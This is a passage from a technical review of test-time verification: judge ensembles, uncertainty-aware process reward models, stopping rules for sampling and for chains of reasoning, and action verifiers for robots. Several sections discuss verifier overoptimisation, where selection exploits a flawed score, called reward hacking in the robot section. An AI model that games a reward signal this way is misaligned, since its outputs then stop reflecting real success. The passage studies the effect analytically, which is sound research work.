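| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.12 | no |
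| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | yes |

The third row could describe the misread chart, where only the visual judge rejects the step. In the last row, the visual judge misreads the chart in the same way as the generator, so the step passes. This is a serious risk in the main experiments, where all three judges and the generator are the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Both papers state that the adjustment leaves the mean unchanged, but this is guaranteed only if all judges have the same λ. With these settings, doubts from the visual judge lower the mean more than doubts from the other judges. *VERDICT* attributes its advantage over plain averaging entirely to the disagreement measure, but some of that advantage could come from this extra weight on the visual judge.

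At each step, the generator proposes three candidates, and the system adds the passing candidate with the highest mean to the solution. If all three fail, which happens at about 15% of steps, the algorithm in *VERDICT* takes the one with the highest mean minus disagreement. It doesn't generate new candidates, although both papers describe the process as a loop that samples again after rejecting a step.

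### Gains and cost

On six benchmarks of spatial reasoning and image understanding, Sinha and colleagues report the following average accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 66.3% |
| Majority vote among answers | 64.6% |
| Step with the highest plain average from the three judges | 68.7% |
| VERDICT | 70.2% |

VERDICT improved on a single answer by 1.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the benchmark. More than 60% of the average gain came from the judges' plain average. Each of five trained critics did worse than the single answer on at least two benchmarks, but the comparison didn't include VisualPRM or VL-PRM. Surprisingly, voting lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 74.6% on one set of science diagrams, although it usually helped in the tests by Ong and colleagues.

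The earlier paper reports a much larger gain of 22 points on CV-Bench-2D, a test of counting and spatial relationships, where the unaided model scored 49.3%. *VERDICT* reports a score of 74.3% for the same unaided model, which reduces the gain to 5 points. The baselines also differ on three of the other five benchmarks, so the smaller gains are safer to rely on.

Disagreement was a weak predictor of a wrong answer. A step from a solution that ended wrong had higher disagreement than a step from one that ended right about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. On a test of depth and distance, 73% of rejected steps belonged to solutions that ended correctly. On another spatial test, 3DSRBench, ranking every candidate without rejecting any gave 60.3% accuracy, slightly better than VERDICT's 59.0%. Lowering the threshold for the mean almost to zero raised accuracy on 3DSRBench to 68.7% but reduced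 it on the other five sets. Disagreement seems more useful as one factor in ranking steps than as a reason to reject them.

The method needs no training data, but it makes nine judge calls per step and takes 3.8 times as long as producing a single answer. With weaker judges of 2 billion parameters, VERDICT scored 0.4 points below the single answer on 3DSRBench, and the plain average scored 1.7 points below it.

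### Small searches and modest pools

VisualPRM's results come only from reranking finished answers. Ong and colleagues tested both reranking and search, while the two methods from Sinha and colleagues steer the solution during generation. All of these searches keep a single path, so they provide little evidence of how a wider beam would perform on images.

None of the four papers measures exploitation directly, which would require tracking both the verifier's scores and true accuracy as the number of candidates grows. Wang and colleagues come closest. They tested pools of up to 128 answers, and performance declined at the largest sizes with the outcome verifier but not with VisualPRM. Ong and colleagues only went from 8 to 16 answers, which added about a point. The 2021 verifier for school word problems declined in pools larger than 128, so VisualPRM's performance could still decline in larger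 pools.

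## Deciding when to stop

Best-of-N draws the same number of answers for every question, although later samples on easy questions waste computation and can lower accuracy. A stopping rule uses the scores so far to decide whether to continue. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a simple rule that ended the search when a proof passed all 64 checks. But most verifiers output a single number per step with no measure of its uncertainty, so a forecast of 0.9 may be precise or little better than a guess.

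### Scores with an error estimate

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a verifier called BetaPRM that outputs two numbers for each step. The mean, μ, is the usual forecast of success. The concentration, κ, indicates how precise that forecast is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1 that is centred on μ and gets narrower as κ grows. Its standard deviation is

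σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.75 and κ = 4, σ is 0.19, so the true success rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. With κ = 99, σ is only 0.04.

BetaPRM learns from VisualPRM's training data, with its 16 continuations per step. If 12 of them succeed, an ordinary PRM learns to predict 0.75, although another 16 might easily give 10 or 14 successes. BetaPRM's loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that its curve gives to the observed count. For a count of 12, three possible curves compare as follows:

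| Predicted curve | Probability of 12 successes in 16 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow, centred on 0.75 | 23% | 1.5 |
| Flat, with every success rate equally likely | 6% | 2.8 |
| Very narrow, centred on 0.5 | 3% | 3.6 |

A narrow curve has the lowest loss if it is in the right place and the highest if it isn't, so training lowers κ for steps where the forecasts tend to be wrong. An extra term in the loss penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed share. Removing that term lowered average best-of-16 accuracy from 36.7% to 35.6%.

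Li and colleagues trained four open models both as BetaPRMs and as ordinary PRMs, then had them choose among the same 16 answers to each mathematical question with images. BetaPRM was more accurate by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. It also penalized steps with a high σ, so the gain is the combined effect of the new training and the penalty. On VisualProcessBench, the two kinds found wrong steps about equally well.

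The same network predicts both numbers from the same data. On unfamiliar questions κ can therefore be too high, just as μ can.

### Stopping when one candidate is clearly ahead

Adaptive Computation Allocation, or ACA, uses these estimates to decide how to spend a budget of up to 16 candidates:

1. Sample a small batch of solutions and score every step.
2. Give each solution a risk-adjusted score S, the average of μ − λσ over its steps, and an uncertainty U, the average of σ.
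3. Take the solution with the highest S as the leader. Its lower bound is S − cU, and each rival's upper bound is S + cU.
4. Stop if the leader's lower bound is higher than every rival's upper bound.
5. Otherwise, go back to a doubtful step in the rival with the highest upper bound, sample new continuations from there, and return to step 2.

The constants λ and c set how heavily uncertainty counts. The table below gives examples for single-step solutions, with both constants set to 1.

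| Candidate | μ | κ | σ | S | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a precise forecast | 0.9 | 99 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Leader with a vague forecast | 0.9 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Rival | 0.7 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The first leader's lower bound of 0.84 is above the rival's upper bound of 0.70, so the search stops. The second leader has the same mean, but its lower bound only equals the rival's upper bound of 0.70, so the search continues. With these constants, the upper bound is the mean, because adding cU cancels the earlier penalty. The rule therefore compares the leader's mean minus two standard deviations with the rival's mean, which is less cautious than the name "upper bound" suggests.

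ACA resumes at the first step where μ minus a multiple of σ is below a set threshold. If no step qualifies, it resumes at the one with the largest σ. In the pencil problem, it might find "All 48 pencils go to the three friends" in a rival solution, keep the earlier line 4 × 12 = 48, and sample new ways to continue from there. This uses fewer tokens than writing a whole new solution.

The rule compares candidates only with each other, which causes two problems. If the leader has a forecast of 0.3 and every rival has 0.1, all with κ = 99, the search stops with an answer that is probably wrong. If several solutions reach the right answer with forecasts near 0.9, none is clearly ahead, so the search continues even though they agree.

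### What the stopping rule saved

ACA generated between 17% and 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 on each of the four benchmarks. The largest reduction was 33.57%, on MathVerse. The next table shows the average accuracy and total token reduction across the four benchmarks for verifiers built on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, which was also the generator.

| Verifier | Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
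|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Best-of-16 | 33.3% | none |
| Ordinary PRM | ACA, stopping on a score margin | 34.5% | 40% |
| Ordinary PRM | ACA, with σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) | 35.5% | 18% |
| BetaPRM | Best-of-16 | 36.4% | none |
| BetaPRM | ACA without early stopping | 35.6% | 16% |
| BetaPRM | Full ACA | 37.7% | 32% |

Early stopping improved accuracy and saved compute. Without it, ACA resampled until the budget ran out and did slightly worse than best-of-16. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra candidates made an imperfect verifier more likely to choose a wrong answer. That would be mild overoptimisation, but the differences are small. On OlympiadBench, the percentages are consistent with a set of 150 questions, which would mean that full ACA answered two more questions correctly than best-of-16.

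Most of the token saving doesn't require κ. An ordinary PRM with a stopping rule based on a simple score margin saved more tokens than BetaPRM and was more accurate than the same PRM with best-of-16. With verifiers built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same rule halved the number of tokens without changing the ordinary PRM's accuracy. BetaPRM was more accurate, but it was already three points ahead of the ordinary PRM without any stopping rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much κ helps the search stop at the right moment.

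### What another sample is worth

ACA doesn't weigh the compute needed for another sample against the sample's likely benefit. Pandora's Box, a classic problem in economics, involves this kind of tradeoff. Each closed box holds a random prize and costs a fee to open, and the player can open any number of boxes but keep only the best prize. Martin Weitzman worked out the optimal strategy in the 1970s. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) apply it to language models in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treating each sampled response as a box and the verifier's score as the prize.

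If all boxes are alike, the best strategy is to stop at the first score that reaches a threshold τ, defined by

average of max(0, score − τ) = cost of one sample

Cinquin and colleagues used the same comparison to choose next steps. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a sample is worth drawing only if it is expected to improve the best score by at least 0.02. A new score beats τ with probability 1 − τ, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − τ)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − τ)²/2, which equals 0.02 when τ = 0.8. One sample in five reaches that threshold, so the search takes five samples on average.

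Accepted answers score 0.9 on average, and best-of-N would need nine samples to match that. After subtracting the penalty for sampling, the threshold rule averages 0.80 per question, compared with 0.74 for best-of-N with six samples, the best fixed number.

If the distribution of scores is known, the threshold stays at 0.8 even after ten bad samples in a row, because the next sample is as likely to score well as the first. In practice the distribution is unknown, and ten low scores suggest that high ones are rare for this question. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold τ from the scores seen so far and stop only when the best score exceeds an upper estimate of it. This keeps the search going when there are few scores to estimate from. As samples accumulate, the estimate approaches the true threshold.

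The scale of raw scores also varies between prompts, so a fixed penalty of 0.02 could be trivial for one prompt and prohibitive for another. Kalayci and colleagues therefore rescale each score relative to the 99th percentile for the same prompt. On two sets of open-ended requests, their method matched the average reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses. That reward is the verifier's own score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers are equally good.

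### Charging for time

Drawing samples one at a time reduces their number but makes the user wait longer. In the example above, a user would wait for five responses in a row on average, while a server with enough capacity could generate nine at once. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) limit the search to two batches of parallel samples and use the speed of the first batch to decide whether to request the second.

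They convert each score to the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that would score lower. This measure is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for any prompt. If the best response so far is at u, a second batch of N responses improves on it by an average of

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

For u = 0.9 and N = 10, this expected gain is 0.038. Suppose each response carries a penalty of 0.001 and each second of waiting a penalty of 0.003. If the first batch was quick and the predicted time for the second is 5 seconds, the total penalty is 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025, which is less than the gain, so the system draws the batch. If the server is busy and the batch would take 12 seconds, the penalty rises to 0.046 and the search stops. The threshold for u is about 0.92 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so the system accepts a lower-scoring response when the server is slow.

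Jacobson and colleagues tested this method on scores from 24 combinations of generator, verifier and prompt set, with simulated waiting times. They added waiting time to the number of responses generated by converting seconds into an equivalent number of responses. When waiting time was not counted, the method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10% fewer responses. A version that knew the true distribution of scores would have needed 25% fewer.

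When waiting time was weighted heavily, the savings depended on how batch size affected speed. If a batch's waiting time grew in proportion to its size, the method saved 28%, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the first batch's speed. If larger batches took no longer than small ones, neither saved anything, because a single large batch was already the best choice. These simulations also assume that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's, which favours the method. AI tools wrote most of the simulation code, and the team acknowledges not reviewing all of it line by line.

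### Sampling until the verifier accepts

A threshold on the score also limits how accurate the final answer can be. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan analysed this in 2024 for the simplest procedure, sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose 20% of the generator's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right.

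A larger budget doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right, which stays at 18 out of 22, so accuracy can't rise above 82%. With up to ten samples, about 8% of such questions end without an accepted answer, and with up to 50, almost none do. Accuracy doesn't fall at large budgets, as it can with best-of-N, because the procedure takes the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the highest score.

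The limit depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. The next table uses the same verifier throughout.

| Right answers among all samples | Right answers among accepted ones | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 17 |

The procedure spends the most computation on the hardest question and returns a wrong answer to it 85% of the time. Stroebl et al. concluded that resampling from a weak generator can't always match a single answer from a much stronger one, however large the compute budget.

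Raising the acceptance threshold can make accepted answers more accurate. If a stricter threshold accepts 45% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, 92% of accepted answers to the middle question are right, and getting one takes about ten samples. But this works only if the stricter threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If the highest scores belong mostly to misleading answers, as in the earlier examples of overoptimisation, it lowers accuracy.

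### Stopping inside one chain of reasoning

The same decision comes up while a reasoning model is writing its chain of thought. A system can pause the chain, ask for a provisional answer, and either return it or let the model continue. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The problem is to find Allen's age in 10 years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109.

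| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The second half of the reasoning added nothing, so stopping at 512 tokens would have been ideal. But a rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would have stopped at 128 tokens and returned 99, which is Allen's age now.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten stopping methods by replaying recorded chains from five open models. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science questions for two of the models.

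| Method | What it monitors | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no reasoning | 38.1% | 51.3% |
| Full reasoning | no early stop | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Statistical Early Exit | uncertainty | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| PUMA | repetitive steps, then a stable answer | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| DEER | confidence in a trial answer | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Answer Convergence | whether the answer has stopped changing | 74.1% | 72.1% |
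| Thought Calibration | the model's internal activations | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Shortest budget that gives a right answer | the correct answer, in hindsight | 89.4% | 89.1% |

Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy largely because it behaved much like full reasoning. The methods that stopped more readily lost accuracy, and stopping once the answer was stable lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points on these models. Thought Calibration did especially badly, but Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain it, so the original version might do better.

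The hindsight result overstates the remaining room for improvement. It counts a question as solved if the model answers correctly at any of the tested lengths, so it is a form of coverage and includes some lucky guesses. On tests of factual accuracy, hindsight raised one model's score from 54% to 73%, but the largest of those tests has only two possible answers per question.

Even so, the audit found that further reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one more often than random variation explains. When models were forced to stop, some kept reasoning in the text of their final answer, and some correct early answers had weaker reasoning behind them than the full chains did.

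### Forecasting the benefit of more reasoning

Most of these methods look for signs that the model has already finished. *Re-FORC*, by Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), instead forecasts how much more reasoning would help. A small network reads the reasoning model's internal activations and predicts the chance of a right answer after 512 more tokens, 1,024 more, and so on up to 8,192. If R is the estimated value of the current answer and ψ the forecast after t more tokens, the model continues as long as, for some t,

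ψ × (1 − R) > λt

where λ is the cost per token and the user can set it for each request. Suppose that every 512 tokens cost 0.10. If the current answer has a value of 0.6 and the forecast for the next 512 tokens is 0.7, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the model continues. Once the current answer reaches 0.9, the gain can't exceed 0.10 and the model stops. It also stops if there is no useful answer yet but every forecast is very low, which saves computation on questions that it probably can't solve.

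The formula overestimates the gain from more reasoning when R is only an estimate. If the current answer has a 60% chance of being right and the forecast for the answer after more reasoning is also 60%, the expected improvement is zero, but the formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. That figure would be correct if the system could tell which of the two answers was right and keep it. A higher λ can offset some of this error.

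On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the method matched the accuracy of fixed cutoffs with 26% less computation for a 4-billion-parameter model. With equal computation, its accuracy was higher by at most about 4 points for each of the three model sizes. Zabounidis and colleagues report that their forecaster is sometimes overconfident, which makes the model continue when it has little chance of improving.

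### Limiting what early stopping loses

A user who needs reliable answers may want to know in advance how many right answers a stopping rule will lose. Dong and colleagues call a question "lost" if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but not with early stopping. Their procedure uses calibration questions with known answers to try to keep lost questions below 5% of the total.

When a stopping rule loses k of n calibration questions, the procedure calculates the probability of k or fewer losses if the true loss rate were exactly 5%. With 99 questions, that probability is 0.6% for no losses and 3.9% for at most one, so a rule that loses one question passes at a 5% error level. The procedure tests candidate rules from the most cautious to the most aggressive and stops at the first failure, which keeps the chance of approving any rule that loses too many questions below 5%. It then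 chooses the approved rule that uses the least compute.

Dong and colleagues compared two kinds of stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and task. The first used a small classifier that combined confidence, the stability of provisional answers, the length of the reasoning, and words such as "wait" that signal backtracking. The second cut off every chain of reasoning at the same length. Both met the same 5% limit.

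On average, the classifier saved 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed cutoff saved 20.5%. With Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, the classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed cutoff, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the fixed cutoff saved 4 to 14 points more than the classifier. Rules based on one signal, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers, as a group saved less than the fixed cutoff in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a strict threshold to stay within the 5% limit, and a rule with such a threshold seldom stops a chain early.

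Asking for provisional answers also adds to the cost, especially if the system must resend the earlier reasoning to the model each time. On the same mathematics tasks, the classifier lost its advantage once resending a token cost more than about 3% to 8% as much as generating one.

The guarantee applies only to questions like those used for calibration. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one task and used it on another, the rule lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task brought the losses back under the limit.

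The 5% limit also doesn't cover questions that the model gets wrong after full reasoning. One of the models answered 41% of MMLU-Pro questions incorrectly when it finished its chain. None of these count as lost, however early the rule stops, and the calibration doesn't identify them. A high score or a stable answer shows that the stopping condition holds, but the answer can still be wrong.

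## Choosing actions for robots and screen-operating agents

A search can discard a wrong step in a written solution without harm, but a robot can't undo pushing a glass off a table, and a screen agent can't take back an email it has sent. Being unable to undo actions also makes training labels harder to get. A Monte Carlo label for a step of the pencil problem requires several completions from exactly the same text, but nobody can return a real kitchen to exactly the same state that many times. People who train action verifiers for robots therefore need another source of labels.

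Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, took theirs from recorded demonstrations. Their experiments use OpenVLA as the policy. OpenVLA is an open vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot arm's next small movement. Each movement is given by seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it.

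### Labels from a single demonstration

At each moment of a recorded demonstration, the researchers sample several movements from a policy and group similar ones. They keep one movement from each group and form every possible pair. They label as preferred the movement in each pair that is closer to what the demonstrator did, measured by the root-mean-square difference between the numbers describing the movements. Over 40,000 recorded runs yielded 20 million pairs without human judging.

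A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters then learns to score movements. Its loss adds a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋ − α(Δ − |s₊ − s₋|)²)

Δ is how much farther the rejected movement is from the demonstration than the preferred one is. The extra term pushes the gap between the two scores towards Δ, so each pair also gives the verifier some information about how much better the preferred movement is. With α = 0.1, the verifier's F1 on clearly different movements was 0.85, compared with 0.83 without the term and 0.81 with α = 1.

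At run time, the system samples five movements from OpenVLA and decides whether to open or close the gripper by majority vote. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the other six numbers that describe each movement, draws 16 candidates from it and executes the one the verifier scores highest. Drawing from this distribution is much faster than running the policy 16 times. But the verifier never compares an open gripper with a closed one, because the vote has already set the gripper command.

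Closeness to one demonstration is not the same as success. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup and a bottle is in the way. The demonstrator moved the cup 3 cm to the left.

| Candidate | Distance from the demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm left | 0.5 cm | passes the bottle |
| 1 cm left | 2 cm | hits the bottle |
| 3 cm right | 6 cm | passes the bottle |

The labels score the collision higher than the detour on the right. The fitted distribution has a similar weakness. If three of the five samples go 3 cm left and two go 3 cm right, their average is 0.6 cm left, so the distribution centres on the bottle. A 1 cm error also has the same effect on the label in mid-air, where it does no harm, as just before the gripper closes, when it can ruin the grasp.

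### What RoboMonkey gained

Despite these flaws, the verifier improved task success. On a real robot arm facing unfamiliar instructions, objects or distractions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts, compared with 14 for OpenVLA alone and 12 for OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier verifier trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data. OpenVLA alone never succeeded at one of the four tasks, putting a banana into a yellow basket. The label only has to be right more often than not, and a movement close to a successful demonstrator's is usually a good one.

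In simulation, RoboMonkey averaged 47.5% success on four tasks, about 9 points above OpenVLA. This comparison slightly favours RoboMonkey, because Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of samples and reported the best result for each task, while OpenVLA on its own had no such setting. On ten longer tasks with a different simulated robot, for which they fine-tuned both the policy and the verifier, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%, although two of the tasks did not improve.

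The system overtook plain OpenVLA only when its verifier was trained on more than a million pairs. Average success in simulation rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as the number of training pairs grew. Kwok and colleagues also trained a verifier to predict the distance to the demonstration directly. The two verifiers performed about equally well in familiar settings, but with unseen instructions and surroundings, the pair-trained verifier chose movements that were 6% closer to the demonstration. rStar-Math's comparison of step verifiers also found a modest advantage for training on pairs.

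Objects keep moving while the computer chooses an action. OpenVLA alone takes about 0.13 seconds to choose a movement on a fast data-centre chip, even with the team's optimised software. RoboMonkey takes about 0.65 seconds to sample and score its 16 candidates, so the robot makes about 1.5 decisions per second instead of seven. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

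### Learning from the robot's own runs

A label based on success would accept the detour on the right. Two projects from 2026 let the policy run, record whether each run succeeded and give every action in the run the same label. This is easy to do, but it mislabels many individual actions. If the robot picks up a block perfectly and drops it at the last moment, the grasp is labeled a failure too.

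Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, start from a classifier that learns to tell actions in successful runs from actions in failed ones. With ideal training, its raw score is

score = log(frequency in successful runs / frequency in failed runs)

where the frequency is that of a particular action in a particular situation. Actions that occur equally often in both kinds of run score 0. Candidates at the same moment share a situation, so a hopeless situation lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change their order.

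At most moments of a run, the policy's samples are nearly identical, so choosing among them hardly matters. DIVER gives these moments less weight in training. At each recorded moment, it samples 32 candidates and measures how much the policy's internal representations of them vary. It expresses this variation as z, the number of standard deviations above the run's average, and weights the moment by e^(0.5z), within limits of 0.4 and 2.5. A moment with z = 1 counts 1.65 times as much as one with average variation, and a moment with z = −1 counts 0.61 times as much.

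Disagreement among samples is only a proxy for how much the choice of action matters. Samples may differ because going left and going right both work, or they may agree on a movement that fails. The researchers checked the proxy in a simulator, which can return to a saved state. At 500 moments, they tried each candidate action and estimated how much the best one improved the chance of success over a random pick. The rank correlation between this improvement and disagreement was 0.49, so disagreement is a useful but rough proxy.

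They tested the weighting on 18 simulated kitchen tasks with two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, drawing 16 candidates per decision.

| Method | Success with π0 | Success with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Random choice among 16 | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Verifier with equal weights | 34.9% | 50.6% |
| DIVER | 38.1% | 54.7% |

The weighting added 3 to 4 points over outcome labels alone. Park and colleagues tuned their settings on these kitchen tasks with π0.5, which may inflate the results in the last column, but they kept the same settings everywhere else. On a real arm, success rose from 56 of 96 attempts to 63 with equal weights and 69 with DIVER. Selection can't help when none of the proposed actions would work. On the kitchen navigation task, π0 had 0% success under every method, presumably because it never proposed a way to succeed.

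DIVER's verifier is a tiny network that uses numbers the policy has already computed, so choosing an action takes about a millisecond. A verifier built on a vision-language model took 0.74 seconds and reached only 50.1% with π0.5. Sampling 16 candidates still takes 0.2 to 0.36 seconds, depending on the policy.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cut the delay further in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, HDH, draws only two candidates. Its verifier has under a million parameters and learns to estimate the chance that the run will succeed if the robot executes a candidate and the policy then continues without help. The researchers trained a separate verifier for each task, using 100 recorded runs per task in simulation.

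On four simulated tasks, HDH succeeded 82.3% of the time, against 78.8% for a single sample and 77.5% for a random choice between two samples. A random pick from two samples has the same distribution as a single sample, so the 1.3-point gap between those two results gives an idea of the noise. HDH's verifier also receives a summary of up to three earlier decisions and their results. Without that history, success was 80.3%. The history added 6.7 and 5.3 points on two tasks, so it must have lowered success by about 2 points on average on the other two.

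The team also used GPT-5 and GPT-6 to choose between the two candidates. Neither had a higher average than HDH, although GPT-5 made only 60 attempts. The median time per decision was 0.68 seconds for a single sample, 0.72 for HDH, 7.4 for GPT-6 and 27.7 for GPT-5. These times include the simulator and, for the GPT models, network delays.

The real-robot gain is larger. Success on three tasks rose from 67 of 150 attempts to 101 of 150, though the gain on one task, taking a cube out of a drawer, could be due to chance. An operator judged each attempt, and Hsieh and colleagues don't report blinding the operator to the method being used.

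### Many choices in one task

Choosing between two candidates can help this much probably because the robot chooses repeatedly. HDH's real robot chooses again after every eight small movements, up to 75 times in a 40-second attempt, while a best-of-N system for mathematics selects once per question.

If 1% of the policy's samples contain a mistake that ruins the task, the chance of getting through 75 decisions is 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes to 0.5% raises this to 69%. A verifier that chooses between two samples at each decision doesn't have to be very good to halve the rate. About 2% of pairs contain one fatal candidate and one safe one, and choosing the safe one in 75% of those pairs is enough.

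Repeated selection also increases the risk of choosing an overrated action. Suppose that one sample in a thousand is a bad movement that outscores every good one. With 16 candidates, a single selection has a 1.6% chance of including such a movement. Over 75 selections, the system scores 1,200 candidates, and the chance that at least one is such a movement rises to 70%. A robot that considers a modest number of candidates per decision can therefore face the same risk over a whole task as it would in a single selection from a very large pool. Whether the task then fails depends on whether the robot can recover.

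Each choice also changes the next image the verifier judges. HDH's verifier learned from runs of the unaided policy, and a guided robot may reach situations that were rare in those runs. The verifier's forecasts also assume that the policy continues without help, although it keeps choosing among the policy's candidates. This second mismatch does no harm if the forecasts are accurate, because choosing the better candidate at every decision can only improve on the unaided policy. But if the forecasts are wrong in unfamiliar situations, one bad choice can lead to another.

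### Choosing without a verifier

A system can use the policy's own confidence instead of training a verifier. *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MG-Select, which runs the policy twice on the same situation, once normally and once with the instruction or the robot's own position hidden. It prefers the candidate actions for which hiding that information makes the greatest difference.

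The policy writes a movement as a sequence of tokens, and at each token MG-Select compares the two sets of probabilities by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 without the instruction. If the instruction changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, but if it changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.02. A candidate's score is the sum over its first five tokens. The first token contributes the same amount to every candidate because nothing precedes it. Scores therefore differ only because the policy's confidence at each later token depends on the tokens before it.

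On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 training demonstrations per task, the policy π0-FAST succeeded 40.2% of the time alone and 43.7% with MG-Select. Jang and colleagues report their best results after also retraining the policy with some inputs randomly hidden, which makes MG-Select's comparison more meaningful. Retraining alone gave 42.7%, and combining it with MG-Select gave 48.1%. The largest gain they highlight, from 5.3% to 14.2% on pick-and-place tasks with 30 demonstrations, also includes the retraining. MG-Select alone reached 7.2% on those tasks.

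A much simpler rule, choosing the movement to which the policy gave the highest probability, did nearly as well as MG-Select. With the retrained policy and four candidates, it reached 46.8%, compared with 48.1% for MG-Select and 43.8% for a single sample. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects and no retraining, MG-Select raised the number of successes from 17 to 23 out of 32 attempts.

Confidence doesn't measure whether the task succeeds, so it can't reveal a mistake that a policy makes repeatedly and confidently. Park and colleagues adapted MG-Select to policies that don't output token probabilities. In their kitchen tests, this version did better than a single sample with π0.5 (51.3% against 43.1%) but worse with π0 (28.6% against 32.2%).

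### More candidates per decision

For each of 1,000 recorded moments, Kwok and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 movements and picked the one closest to the demonstration. This reduced the distance from the demonstration by 59% compared with OpenVLA's single movement. With more than 100 completely random movements, the closest one also beat OpenVLA's. These results are the robot equivalent of coverage, and they depend on a selector that already has the demonstrator's movement.

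With 64 candidates, RoboMonkey's learned verifier reduced the distance to the demonstration by 21%. V-GPS achieved at most a small improvement, and its choices got worse beyond 8 candidates, which the researchers describe as exploitation of its score. They conclude that RoboMonkey resists reward hacking. But they measured both verifiers by distance to the demonstration, which RoboMonkey learned to predict and V-GPS did not. In the bottle example, a verifier that chose the detour on the right would look exploited by this measure. V-GPS did lower task success on the robot, so its scores probably had real flaws. The experiment doesn't show how RoboMonkey's task success changes as candidates are added.

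Park and colleagues measured success at different numbers of candidates. The table gives their results for π0 on ten long simulated tasks, where a single sample succeeded 83.5% of the time.

| Preferred candidate | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest DIVER score | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Highest score from an earlier outcome classifier | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
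| Most familiar from recorded runs | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| Most typical of the candidates | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |

DIVER kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 32. With 16 and 32 candidates, choosing the most typical movement did slightly worse than taking a single sample. Like majority voting, that rule can't select a rare good candidate. After retraining, MG-Select's success rate in its own kitchen test was 48.1% with 4 candidates, 46.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 64, which looks more like noise than a trend.

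None of these experiments tracks the verifier's score alongside task success, which Gao and colleagues did for text, so they show only the average gain. HDH used only two candidates, so its results don't show how larger pools would perform.

### A verifier that reasons about each action

The actions discussed so far are movements of a few centimetres. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated household agents that choose whole actions, such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table", which the simulator then carries out. Mistakes at this level tend to be about meaning or the order of actions, so a verifier can explain them in words.

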